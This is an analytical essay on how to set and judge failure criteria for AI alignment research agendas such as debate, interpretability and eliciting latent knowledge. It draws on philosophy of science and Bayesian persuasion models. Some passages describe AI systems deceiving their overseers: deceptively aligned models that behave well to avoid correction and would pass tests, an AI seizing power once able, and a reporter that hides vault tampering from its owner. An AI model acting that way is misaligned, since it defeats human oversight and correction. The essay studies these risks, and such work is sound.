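# Who should set the failure criteria for an alignment research agenda

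## What it means for an alignment research agenda to fail

AI alignment is the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the view of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks this is difficult because people usually give machines a fixed objective to optimise, and no objective that a person writes down quite captures what people want.

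An alignment research agenda is a connected programme of work, usually lasting years, based on a claim about how it will help make AI systems safe. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field, calls this claim the theory of change. Its entry on "pragmatic interpretability" states the theory that light tools for reading and steering a model's internals will soon provide developers with ways to detect hidden goals. Three agendas will serve as examples. Debate trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside its neural network. Agent foundations studies agency, goals and reasoning mathematically, on the view that nobody can safely build a powerful agent without understanding what an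 agent is.

Some alignment research agendas will not work, and it would be good to find out which before years of work and funding have gone into them. A failure criterion is a result, stated before anyone judges the work, that would count as showing that the agenda has failed. The criterion could come from the agenda's proposer, a critic who expects the agenda to fail or has the job of showing that it does, a panel of reviewers from neither side picked by a funder, or opponents working together. Who should write it depends partly on what failure means, and an agenda can fail in at least three ways.

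### Three ways to fail

The simplest way for an alignment research agenda to fail is for its method not to work. Debate, for example, does not do what its proposers say it does if a skilled liar persuades human judges as easily as an honest debater does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) identifies this as a condition under which the approach breaks down. Interpretability methods that look for a concept such as honesty in a model's activations could fail in a similar way, because the behaviour that matters for safety may not correspond to any stable representation inside the network. Experiments can expose failures like these.

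A method can also work without reducing the risk. Interpretability tools might reliably show that a model is lying without giving anyone a way to make it stop. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this as a real problem but does not think it defeats empirical research. Or the method may be so burdensome that developers never adopt it, which even a very good experiment on the method itself would not reveal. Dung and Mai's deliberately silly example is a rule to build only 2010-level AI systems, which would be safe but which hardly anyone would follow. Their serious example is iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs and then trains new systems on the combined result. As far as they know, it has produced no state-of-the-art system, and they attribute this to the work of having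 a human break up every task.

A method can also fail by working on today's systems but not on the more capable ones it is needed for. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they like, is a standard part of training current language models. It stops working when the answers go well beyond what the raters can assess. Dung and Mai suspect that debate has a similar limit, since gorillas could not judge a debate between humans in any format. They marked four of the seven techniques they examined as liable to fail if AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than experiments.

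These failures call for different evidence. Judges' accuracy in a debate experiment is evidence about whether debate works, but it has little to do with whether a company would pay for debate, and it is only indirect evidence about how judges would cope with a system far cleverer than they are. A proposer acting in good faith could therefore write a criterion that covers only the experiment and misses many of the ways the agenda could fail.

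A flaw in an alignment research agenda is fatal if, unless repaired, it stops the agenda from achieving the main thing its proposers promised. For example, a technique's failure on superhuman systems is fatal if the technique's proposers promised safe superintelligence, but it may not be if they promised a better monitor for next year's chatbots.

### Why one bad result rarely settles it

Philosophers of science explained why research programmes are hard to refute long before alignment agendas existed. Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child and the case did not seem to Popper to fit the theory. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his experience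 of a thousand such cases, and Popper suspected that he would now count this one as further support. Popper objected that the theory could explain any behaviour, including a man drowning a child and a man dying to save one, so a case that fitted it was no evidence for it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, could have been contradicted by observation. It implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place, and the photographs from the 1919 eclipse could have shown them where everyone before Einstein would have expected.

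A confirming verdict is a favourable result from a test that a flawed agenda would probably have passed too. Alfred Adler, for example, claimed a thousand such results for his psychological theory.

Popper argued that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", with agreement on which observations would refute the theory. He asked what clinical responses would refute psychoanalysis "to the satisfaction of the analyst", and whether analysts had ever discussed the matter. The proposers' agreement matters because a critic can write an excellent criterion that they never accept, and its result may then leave their beliefs unchanged.

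Agreement is also harder than it sounds, because scientists can't test a hypothesis on its own. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this point to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it from physics to all knowledge. To derive a prediction from a theory, a scientist needs assumptions about instruments and background conditions, among other things. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist and the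 error was in Newton's theory.

Suppose a debate experiment finds that judges are no more accurate after hearing the debate than before. The proposers can reply that the debaters were too weak, the judges untrained, or the questions badly chosen. Any of these explanations may be true, but the proposers would also offer them if debate did not work.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who started from Popper's ideas but departed from them, thought such replies were often reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he judged whole research programmes, each a sequence of theories that share a hard core of central claims, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists adjust the belt and keep the core. For debate, the core might be that truth has the advantage in an argument, and the belt would be the assumptions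 about judges, debaters and rules. Lakatos held that all theories are "born refuted and die refuted", so a few failed predictions don't show that a programme has failed. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, as Newton's mechanics predicted when and where Halley's comet would return. It is degenerating if its new predictions keep failing, or if its defenders make none and only explain away problems after they appear.

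A failure criterion should therefore list the excuses that will not count. If everyone agrees before the debate experiment that the judges are good enough, no one can blame the judges afterwards. The criterion can also cover a run of results, such as several repairs in a row that led to no new predictions. Lakatos does not say how long to wait before abandoning a programme, and he insisted that degenerating programmes sometimes recover. That is fair as history, but it gives little help to a funder who has to decide on a renewal by March.

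### Which agendas anyone can check

Some kinds of research leave more room to excuse failure than others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some alignment work, researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles normal science, with experiments, rival interpretations and further predictions. One of his examples is a study that tested whether different auditing techniques could uncover a hidden objective in a language model. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because evaluators can't rely on an experiment or a formal proof when they need a verdict, so they have to think and argue. Carlsmith includes attempts to formalise agency and the early papers on debate in this category, and he rates humanity's record at judging such work as pretty weak.

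Work can become easier to check over time. Carlsmith notes that as models improved, researchers became able to test claims about oversight methods that had begun as theory. If an agent foundations programme produces neither theorems nor predictions, there is very little to base a failure criterion on.

AI systems have begun to do the easier alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes systems that test hundreds of ideas against fixed benchmarks, using training runs that take about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, trained a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 until it nearly matched the production version's alignment score on Petri, an automated auditing tool. According to the paper, these systems have no score to improve without benchmarks.

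A benchmark score is only a proxy for alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers instead measure proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. The paper calls this judgement a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for a good answer, and Bowkis and colleagues think people get the harder tasks of this kind systematically wrong. So a precise threshold is easiest to write for agendas that have a good proxy, but meeting it may not reduce any risk.

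### Five powers, and who might hold them

Setting and applying a failure criterion involves five powers, which can be split among several people. In the case of debate, someone chooses the claim to test, such as that judges who hear a debate answer more accurately than judges who hear a single adviser. Someone sets the threshold, which might be two percentage points or ten. Someone runs the test, and so controls the prompts, the choice of judges and the number of attempts. Someone rules on whether a six-point gain with inexperienced judges is a failure or a near miss. And someone acts on the ruling, by ending the funding or by withdrawing a claim from a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A failure criterion that triggers such a consequence is called a kill criterion.

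Anyone who holds one of these powers can undo what the others do. A critic who sets a strict threshold achieves little if the proposer has already chosen a claim that is easy to meet. Even when a fair test clearly shows failure, the funding will continue if the only person who can stop it prefers not to.

The argument for letting proposers set the criteria is that they know which assumption the work most depends on and where the method has been shaky in ways that never reached a paper. There is a little evidence that they will admit to weaknesses. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine of them. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot with a single coder, and its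 confidence interval allows for independent checks in up to about 28% of papers. Navaie also calls the limitations marker a deliberately low bar. An author can discuss weaknesses without naming any result that would end the work.

Lakatos's case for patience gives proposers a further argument for setting the criteria themselves. An outsider who took the unexpected orbit of Uranus as a refutation of Newtonian mechanics would have abandoned the theory that astronomers used to find Neptune.

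Critics have no stake in an agenda passing its test, which matters a lot when someone must decide what to blame for a bad result. Some sociologists of science hold that careers, allegiances and the pursuit of influence largely determine which belief scientists give up after a failed prediction. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that they draw a radical conclusion from a weak form of the Duhem-Quine thesis. Even if Laudan is right, a proposer who can blame either the agenda or the judges' training has an obvious reason to blame the training.

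Critics, however, may have a stake in an agenda being judged a failure, and they often disagree with its proposer about much more than the agenda itself. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and still could not tell who was right. A failure criterion from either camp could easily make that whole dispute part of judging the agenda.

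### The test that nobody can run in time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the assumption so far that some test could come out badly early enough to matter, at least for the case they care about most. They make their argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before is the period when no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, and After is when one is. Researchers have to test a technique Before, but it has to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to learn whether he would be safe as dictator of the country. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up, but that reveals little about how he would behave with an army. They argue that tricking a weaker AI into thinking it could seize power doesn't solve this problem either, because an AI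 that falls for fake options is different from one that sees real ones.

The problem is worse with a deceptively aligned model, which has an objective of its own and behaves well to avoid correction. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* notes that such a model would, by hypothesis, pass any behavioural test, and each pass would count as confirmation.

Carlsmith grants that nobody can safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see what happens. But he replies that empirical research routinely supports predictions about cases nobody has observed. For example, he is quite confident, from what he knows of a man named Bob, that Bob would not stab him with a butcher's knife, even though he has never tested this by handing Bob one. The dispute is over whether this kind of confidence carries over to a mind much stronger than any yet studied.

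A method that must work on superhuman systems usually has to meet conditions that researchers can check much earlier, and failure criteria can be based on those conditions. Debate needs honest arguments to beat dishonest ones, so if dishonest debaters keep winning on moderately difficult questions, that already counts against it. An interpretability method meant to catch a scheming superintelligence should be able to find a hidden objective that researchers have planted in a small model. Failing a necessary condition is evidence against the agenda now, but passing it proves little about whether the method will work on superhuman systems. The difficulty of testing these methods in advance is therefore a much bigger problem for people who want to certify an agenda than for people who want to stop a bad one early.

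Researchers still have to show that the condition is necessary for the agenda to succeed. Debate might fail today because current debaters argue poorly, and work once they argue better. Researchers also need to check separately an early test's severity, which is how likely the test was to expose a flaw that was there.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of how hard it can be to tell that a theory has failed. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for completing one interstellar delivery, and destruction if it fails. Scientists using Newton's mechanics would fail despite the theory's many successful predictions, because it breaks down at speeds near that of light. One of the few warnings available beforehand was a small discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and the theory's prediction. Astronomers attributed it to an unseen planet, and the last time they had explained a discrepancy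 that way, they had found Neptune.

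## Checking whether a criterion could detect a flaw

A funder can check a failure criterion before anyone runs the test by asking how often an agenda that does not work would pass. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this question. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for a result to support a claim: the result must agree with the claim, and the agreement must be very likely to have been worse if the claim were false. Severity is the probability in the second condition.

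When a test can only be passed or failed, the severity of a pass is the share of flawed agendas that would have failed. If 80% of flawed agendas would pass, the severity is 20%. Mayo notes that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough, so a proposer who worked hard on a test that could not have exposed the problem learns very little from passing it.

The same result can test one claim severely and another hardly at all. In Mayo's example, 100 measurements of the temperature of a body of water have a mean of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were 150 or less, at least 98% of such samples would have had a lower mean, so the claim that the water is above 150 has passed a severe test. This percentage, the severity, is 84% for the claim that the water is above 151 and 16% for the claim that it is above 153. Similarly, a six-point gain in judges'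 accuracy could be strong evidence that debate helps judges at all but weak evidence that it helps them by five points. A criterion should therefore specify how large an effect the agenda needs.

### What a pass is worth

A test that is hard to pass can still be useless. If only 10% of flawed agendas pass, but only 10% of sound ones do too, a pass gives the funder no evidence that an agenda is sound. Mayo and Spanos exclude this case with the first condition, which requires the result to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

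Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence, put both pass rates into one ratio. P(pass | sound) is the probability that a sound agenda passes, and P(pass | flawed) is the probability that a flawed one does. The funder multiplies the odds that the agenda is sound by the ratio of the two:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)

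Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 30% chance of being sound, or odds of 3 to 7, and uses a test that 95% of sound agendas pass. If 80% of flawed agendas also pass, the ratio of the two pass rates is about 1.2, and a pass raises the funder's estimate only to about 34%. If 20% of flawed agendas pass, the ratio is 4.75, and a pass raises the estimate to about 67%. The table gives the results for other pass rates.

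| Flawed agendas that pass | Severity of a pass | Chance of soundness after a pass | Chance of soundness after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 3% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 3% |
| 5% | 95% | 89% | 2% |

Failing an easy test is still evidence of a flaw, as the second row shows, but four out of five flawed agendas pass it.

The funder may not need to know these pass rates exactly, and nobody does. To raise the probability that an agenda is sound from 30% to 50%, sound agendas must pass at least 7/3 times as often as flawed ones. If 95% of sound agendas pass, no more than about 41% of flawed ones can. The funder then only has to judge whether flawed agendas would pass more often than that. One way to find out is to test something deliberately broken. For debate, experimenters could shuffle the transcripts so that judges read arguments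 about the wrong question. If accuracy still rises by the required amount, something other than the debate is producing the gain.

P(pass | flawed) can easily look small if you consider only one flaw. In Mayo's example, a single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% of swans are white by an infinite factor. But it is hardly a test of the 90% claim, because a white swan would also be unsurprising if only 30% or 60% of swans were white.

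The same mistake can badly mislead a funder. Suppose half of all flawed agendas don't work at all, and the other half work on today's systems but will fail on more capable ones. An experiment on today's systems catches 90% of the first kind, but the second kind passes as often as sound agendas do. A funder who considers only the first kind will believe that a pass raises the probability that an agenda is sound from 30% to about 80%. In fact, about 53% of all flawed agendas pass, so the correct probability is about 44%.

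### When the proposer designs the test

Whoever designs a test chooses its pass rates, within limits, and may care more about the resulting decision than about the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analyses a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant and must report the full result to a judge. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

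The example also applies to a proposer and a funder who funds any agenda with at least a 50% chance of being sound. If an agenda starts with a 30% chance, the funder rejects it without a test. The proposer's best test is one that every sound agenda passes, along with three sevenths of the flawed ones. Out of 100 agendas, 30 are sound and 70 are flawed, so 30 sound and 30 flawed agendas pass. An agenda that passes therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being sound, and the funder funds all 60 while knowing that only 30 are sound.

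The proposer has not lied, and the funder knows exactly what the proposer was trying to do. But the funder decides correctly only 70% of the time, which is no better than with no test. Without a test, the funder would reject everything, which is right for the 70 flawed agendas and wrong for the 30 sound ones. With the proposer's test, the funder is right about the 30 sound agendas and the 40 flawed ones that fail, and wrong about the 30 flawed ones that pass. A fully informative test would let the funder decide all 100 correctly, but only 30 agendas would receive money, instead of 60.

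The funder's threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If funding a flawed agenda does as much harm as funding a sound one does good, the break-even point is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the break-even point is 80%. A proposer who knows this has to design a stricter test. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, give the general formula for the largest share of flawed cases that can pass:

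P(pass | flawed) = [prior / (1 − prior)] × [(1 − threshold) / threshold]

With a 30% prior and an 80% threshold, this comes to about 11%. The proposer's test is then much harder to pass, but a funder whose break-even point is 80% still gains nothing from it, because the benefits of the good grants cancel the harm from the bad ones.

The proposer also has to know what the funder believes at the start. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior. Guessing too high can hurt the proposer. If a proposer designs the test for a funder who initially gives the agenda a 35% chance of being sound, about 54% of flawed agendas will pass. If the funder's initial estimate is really 30%, a pass raises it to only 44%, and the funder rejects everything. A proposer who is unsure of the funder's views therefore has a selfish reason to choose a harder test.

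Kamenica and Gentzkow show that people benefit from designing a test only if the decision would otherwise go against them. A proposer whose funding will be renewed by default has nothing to gain from an informative test and would do best with one that every agenda passes, including flawed ones.

### When the critic designs the test

Now suppose the funder starts out 70% confident that the agenda is sound, and so would fund it by default. A critic who wants it rejected designs a test that every flawed agenda fails, along with as many sound ones as the funder will tolerate, which is just under three sevenths of them. At exactly three sevenths, an agenda that failed would still have a 50% chance of being sound, and the funder would fund it.

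Out of 100 agendas, all 30 flawed ones fail, and so do almost 30 of the 70 sound ones. The funder therefore rejects nearly 60 agendas, and about 70% of its decisions are right, the same as with no test. As before, the funder knows what the critic is doing and cannot do better by ignoring the result. Although a critic's test looks much tougher than a proposer's, it can be just as uninformative.

With a 30% prior, the critic would not want a test. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) makes this point about a defence lawyer, who prefers to gather no information when the judge would acquit anyway. So designing the test benefits the proposer when the funder is sceptical and the critic when the funder is favourable.

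In both examples the funder can fully trust a verdict that goes against the test's designer, because only flawed agendas fail the proposer's test and only sound ones pass the critic's. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that when the designer gets the worst possible decision, the person deciding is certain it is the right one. Real tests are never this reliable, because sound agendas sometimes fail through bad luck. Still, a funder should usually take a failure more seriously than a pass when the proposer designed the test, and a pass more seriously than a failure when a critic did.

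### When both sides can test

Gentzkow and Kamenica find that the judge learns the whole truth if the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can both investigate. Suppose the results so far leave a funder 60% confident in an alignment agenda, which is enough to fund it. The critic loses nothing by testing further, because the funder is already going to fund the agenda, and another test might expose a flaw. If the results leave the funder at 40%, which is too low for funding, the proposer has the same reason to continue. At least one of them has a reason to keep testing until the funder is certain.

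The argument works only if each side can add information but not remove it, tests require no resources, and each side can run any test, including one that builds on the other side's results. The funder must also be able to take in everything, because otherwise one side could hide a bad result among a hundred irrelevant ones.

Without such conditions, competition may not help. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can make people reveal more or less, depending on which tests each side can run. In their 2016 paper, competition helps because each side can, on its own, move the funder to any better-informed position. An outside critic of an interpretability agenda can't do this without access to the model's weights. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines people who start with different beliefs, and also concludes that senders reveal more in some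 settings and less in others.

Opponents may also both want to keep something secret. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine a trial to determine whether the CIA tortured a confession out of a terrorist. The lawyers disagree about the verdict, but neither wants terrorists to learn the CIA's methods, and the more they care about this, the less they may reveal. The proposer and critic of an alignment agenda could similarly want to avoid a test whose result would show people how to get around a safety measure.

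Competition can even draw attention to the wrong question. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct a case in which two senders both reveal something of little use to the person deciding and nothing about what matters. Everyone would be better off if they revealed only the important facts, but neither can withdraw what the other has made public. A proposer and a critic might similarly spend a year testing whether debate improves accuracy on trivia questions and leave the funder knowing nothing about whether it would work on dangerous ones.

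A laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, provides some support for the basic prediction. It compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Single senders used noisy tests, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory predicts, and receivers went along with them. Two competing senders together revealed more than a single sender did, and the first of the two relied less on noise.

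Like competition between a proposer and a critic, competition between proposals can help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models several proposers who each reveal information about their own proposal's quality to win over the same person. As the number of proposers grows, each reveals more, and with infinitely many they reveal everything. So a funder who compares many agendas in one round may learn more about each than one who considers renewals separately.

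### Who decides when to stop testing

Real tests cost money, and whoever pays for them can give up. Henry and Ottaviani model a company that pays for research on a product and an evaluator who decides whether to approve it. The results raise or lower the chance that the product is worth approving, but the company wants approval even if it isn't. The company abandons the research if the chance falls too low and seeks approval if it rises high enough. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of setting that upper threshold, which they match to stages in the history of American drug regulation.

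In the early twentieth century, drug companies could largely decide when to stop testing. In the model, a company with this power can apply only once, and does so as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve. This is the proposer's test from the earlier example, reached one result at a time. When research is free and delay does no harm, no good products are lost, but too many bad ones are approved.

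Congress passed a stricter law in 1938 after a drug containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people. Regulators gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence. Because the evaluator in the model doesn't pay for the research, it keeps asking for more. The company expects this and gives up sooner when results are poor. The evaluator approves fewer bad products, but the company also abandons more good ones.

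The 1962 amendments, which followed the birth defects caused by thalidomide, moved regulators towards setting the standard before research began. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an evaluator who can commit to a standard in advance chooses a more lenient one than an evaluator who can always ask for more evidence, because leniency persuades the company to keep going. They prove that commitment leaves both the evaluator and the company at least as well off. An evaluator should therefore announce the standard early and stick to it, even if that means approving something it would by then prefer to test again.

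Committing to a threshold can also help a funder who is otherwise too easy to satisfy. Suppose the funder in the 30% example, whose real break-even point is 50%, makes a binding promise to fund no agenda with less than an 80% chance of being sound. The proposer then has to design a test that only about 11% of flawed agendas pass, and the funder's decisions are right 92.5% of the time instead of 70%. The promise must be binding because the funder would be tempted to break it for an agenda with a 60% chance of being sound. If tests are free and nobody minds waiting, the funder can get a test that every flawed agenda fails by promising to fund only agendas that are certain to be sound.

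Henry and Ottaviani find that this ranking reverses once research is expensive enough or delay matters enough. Letting the company decide when to stop is then better for the two parties combined, because a demanding evaluator makes the company give up on too many good products and delays approval for longer than is worthwhile. By analogy, a small team that pays for its own experiments might abandon a sound agenda because the funder's criterion is too expensive to meet. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for the decisive test.

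The reversal may not hold for AI safety, because the model adds up only the payoffs of the company and the evaluator. It counts a company's gain from approval as a benefit to society even when the product is bad, and it leaves out harm to anyone else. If a developer relies on a flawed safety method, most of the people at risk may be neither the proposer nor the funder. Including harm to them would raise the standard for approval and weaken the case for letting the proposer decide when to stop.

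The model also suggests that a criterion should sometimes change. Henry and Ottaviani report a result by the economist McClellan, who allows the evaluator's standard to depend on the results so far. The evaluator's best rule starts with a fixed standard and, to keep the company from quitting, lowers it after enough bad news, but never below the break-even point. The evaluator commits to this schedule at the start, which is quite different from lowering the standard because a proposer asks for it after a bad result.

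### Hidden runs and altered results

The most important assumption in the calculations so far is that the funder knows the test's design and hears the true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable in some settings. For example, prosecutors in the United States must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and researchers who want to publish a clinical trial in a major medical journal must register it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the outcome is the same if the proposer can withhold results but not fake them, provided the funder knows which test the proposer ran, because the funder can treat a withheld result as a fail.

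The problem is much worse if the funder doesn't know how many times the proposer ran the test. Suppose that 20% of flawed agendas pass on any one run, and the proposer runs the test five times and reports only the best result. If the runs are independent, a flawed agenda will pass at least once about 67% of the time, and nearly every sound agenda will too. A pass then raises the probability that the agenda is sound from 30% to only about 39%, but a funder who thinks the test was run once will put it at 67%.

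This is Mayo's main disagreement with advocates of Bayes factors, which are ratios like the one in the calculation above. Mayo objects that a Bayes factor depends only on how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, and so ignores whether researchers tried many analyses or chose the hypothesis after seeing the data. Funders can avoid the problem by asking how often a flawed agenda would be reported as passing, given everything the proposer did, including repeated runs, discarded questions and any threshold chosen after seeing the data. To do this, they need to see more than the final result.

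Sometimes the person reporting a test result can change it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose report is sometimes honest and sometimes dictated by a political leader, while the firm reading it cannot tell which. Suppose 30% of agendas are sound, and an honest test would pass 95% of sound agendas and 20% of flawed ones. If there is a one in four chance that the proposer can dictate a pass, about 96% of sound agendas and 40% of flawed ones get a reported pass. The probability that an agenda with a reported pass is sound then falls from about 67% to about 51%.

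A funder who reasons perfectly will discount the result, which can hurt the proposer too. The proposer's best test in the original example leaves the funder at exactly 50% after a pass, so even a small chance of a false report would make the funder reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating benefits proposers more than committing to a known test and reporting the result honestly. Proposers facing careful funders should therefore want outsiders to be able to check their work.

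Funders may not be that careful. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions.

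## Letting the proposers set the criterion

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor designs a test to win. Few researchers would see themselves that way, but a field can fill up with easy tests even if everyone in it is honest, because the people who believe a theory usually choose the experiments that test it. The broadest evidence of this comes from the neuroscience of consciousness.

Yaron and colleagues (2022), in *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies*, collected 412 experiments whose authors had interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories of consciousness. They recorded each experiment's methods, such as whether participants had to report what they saw, and which theory its authors took it to support. They trained a classifier to predict from the methods alone whether an experiment would support each of three theories, leaving out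 the fourth because it had too few experiments. The classifier was right about 80% of the time. Predictions based only on how often each theory gets support would have been right about 68% of the time, so using the methods removed about two fifths of the errors.

Few of the experiments put a theory at much risk. Only 35% set out to test a theory's predictions, while in 41% the authors brought in a theory after they had the results. Just 7% tested predictions from more than one theory, and 15% challenged a theory. Setting out to test a prediction seemed to help, because those experiments challenged theories more often than the others did, but they still tended to find what the theory predicted. For example, global neuronal workspace theory predicts that the brain activity linked to awareness appears late after a stimulus, while recurrent processing theory predicts that it appears early. Among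 experiments designed to test a theory, those supporting the workspace theory found this activity after an average of 340 milliseconds, and those supporting recurrent processing theory found it after an average of 228.

None of this shows that anyone chose their methods in order to win, because the theories may be about different things. Of the experiments supporting integrated information theory, 79% studied states such as wakefulness and anaesthesia, whereas 73% of those supporting the global neuronal workspace theory studied what people are conscious of at a given moment. Cleeremans concludes in *Theory as adversarial collaboration* that the classifier's success does not necessarily indicate pervasive bias. Mudrik (2025), one of the database's creators, thinks the differences in method could still bias the literature towards confirmation. When Yaron and colleagues analysed the two types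 of study separately, a study's methods were much worse at predicting which theory it supported, and no better than chance for studies of conscious states. They also accepted each author's interpretation as published and could not count unpublished experiments.

Before a proposer runs a test, the funder could show the design to someone who has no opinion about the agenda and ask them to predict the result. If they are confident that the agenda will pass whether or not it is sound, a pass will provide very little evidence for it.

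### A diamond that may not be there

Some alignment researchers have set themselves a standard they expected most of their own ideas to fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, did this for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, which are too complicated for its owner to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system then looks for actions for which the predicted video shows the diamond safe. But some of those actions let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake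 picture of it.

To predict the fake picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a second part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the reporter answers honestly, the owner can reject plans that involve tampering.

ARC tests ideas for training the reporter with a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who tries to describe a situation in which the strategy fails. One person can play both parts, and no one has to train a model.

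In the report's opening round, the builder proposes to train the reporter only on situations so simple that people are sure of the right answer. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers easy questions honestly will do the same with hard ones.

The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and the humans each represent the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The humans' net has a variable for the diamond's location. The predictor's net instead has a variable for what is at each point in space.

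The builder then describes the reporter that training should produce, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. It would search the predictor's variables for the diamond, find it in the robber's bag, and report that the diamond is gone.

Finally, the breaker describes a bad reporter that would do equally well in training. This reporter, the human simulator, takes the predicted video, works out what a human watching it would believe, and gives that as its answer. On the easy examples the human is always right, so the human simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator, and training doesn't favor either one. But when the camera shows a convincing fake, the human simulator says the diamond is safe. The breaker wins the round, and the builder has to come up with something else.

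A single plausible counterexample defeats a strategy, however unlikely the situation is to arise. This makes the test very severe, because the breaker is free to imagine the worst case and expose a serious flaw. But a strategy that would work on every real AI system could also fail, since ARC admits that the breaker's situations "may or may not come up in practice". So although the proposers designed this test, its results resemble those of a critic's test, in that passing would be impressive but failing is weaker evidence about whether the strategy would be useful.

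ARC's test for the agenda as a whole was much weaker. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it difficult. Almost any year of competent work would meet that target. They had a demanding test for rejecting individual strategies but had not said what would make them stop looking for one that worked.

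### Paying people to beat the breaker

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered outsiders money to play the builder by proposing solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need to think of a new one, but it did not have to solve the problem. Such a proposal would earn at least $5,000, and could earn $50,000 if ARC found it new and promising enough or needed a new idea to break it.

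The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The money went to 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. No one won $50,000. Most entrants explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

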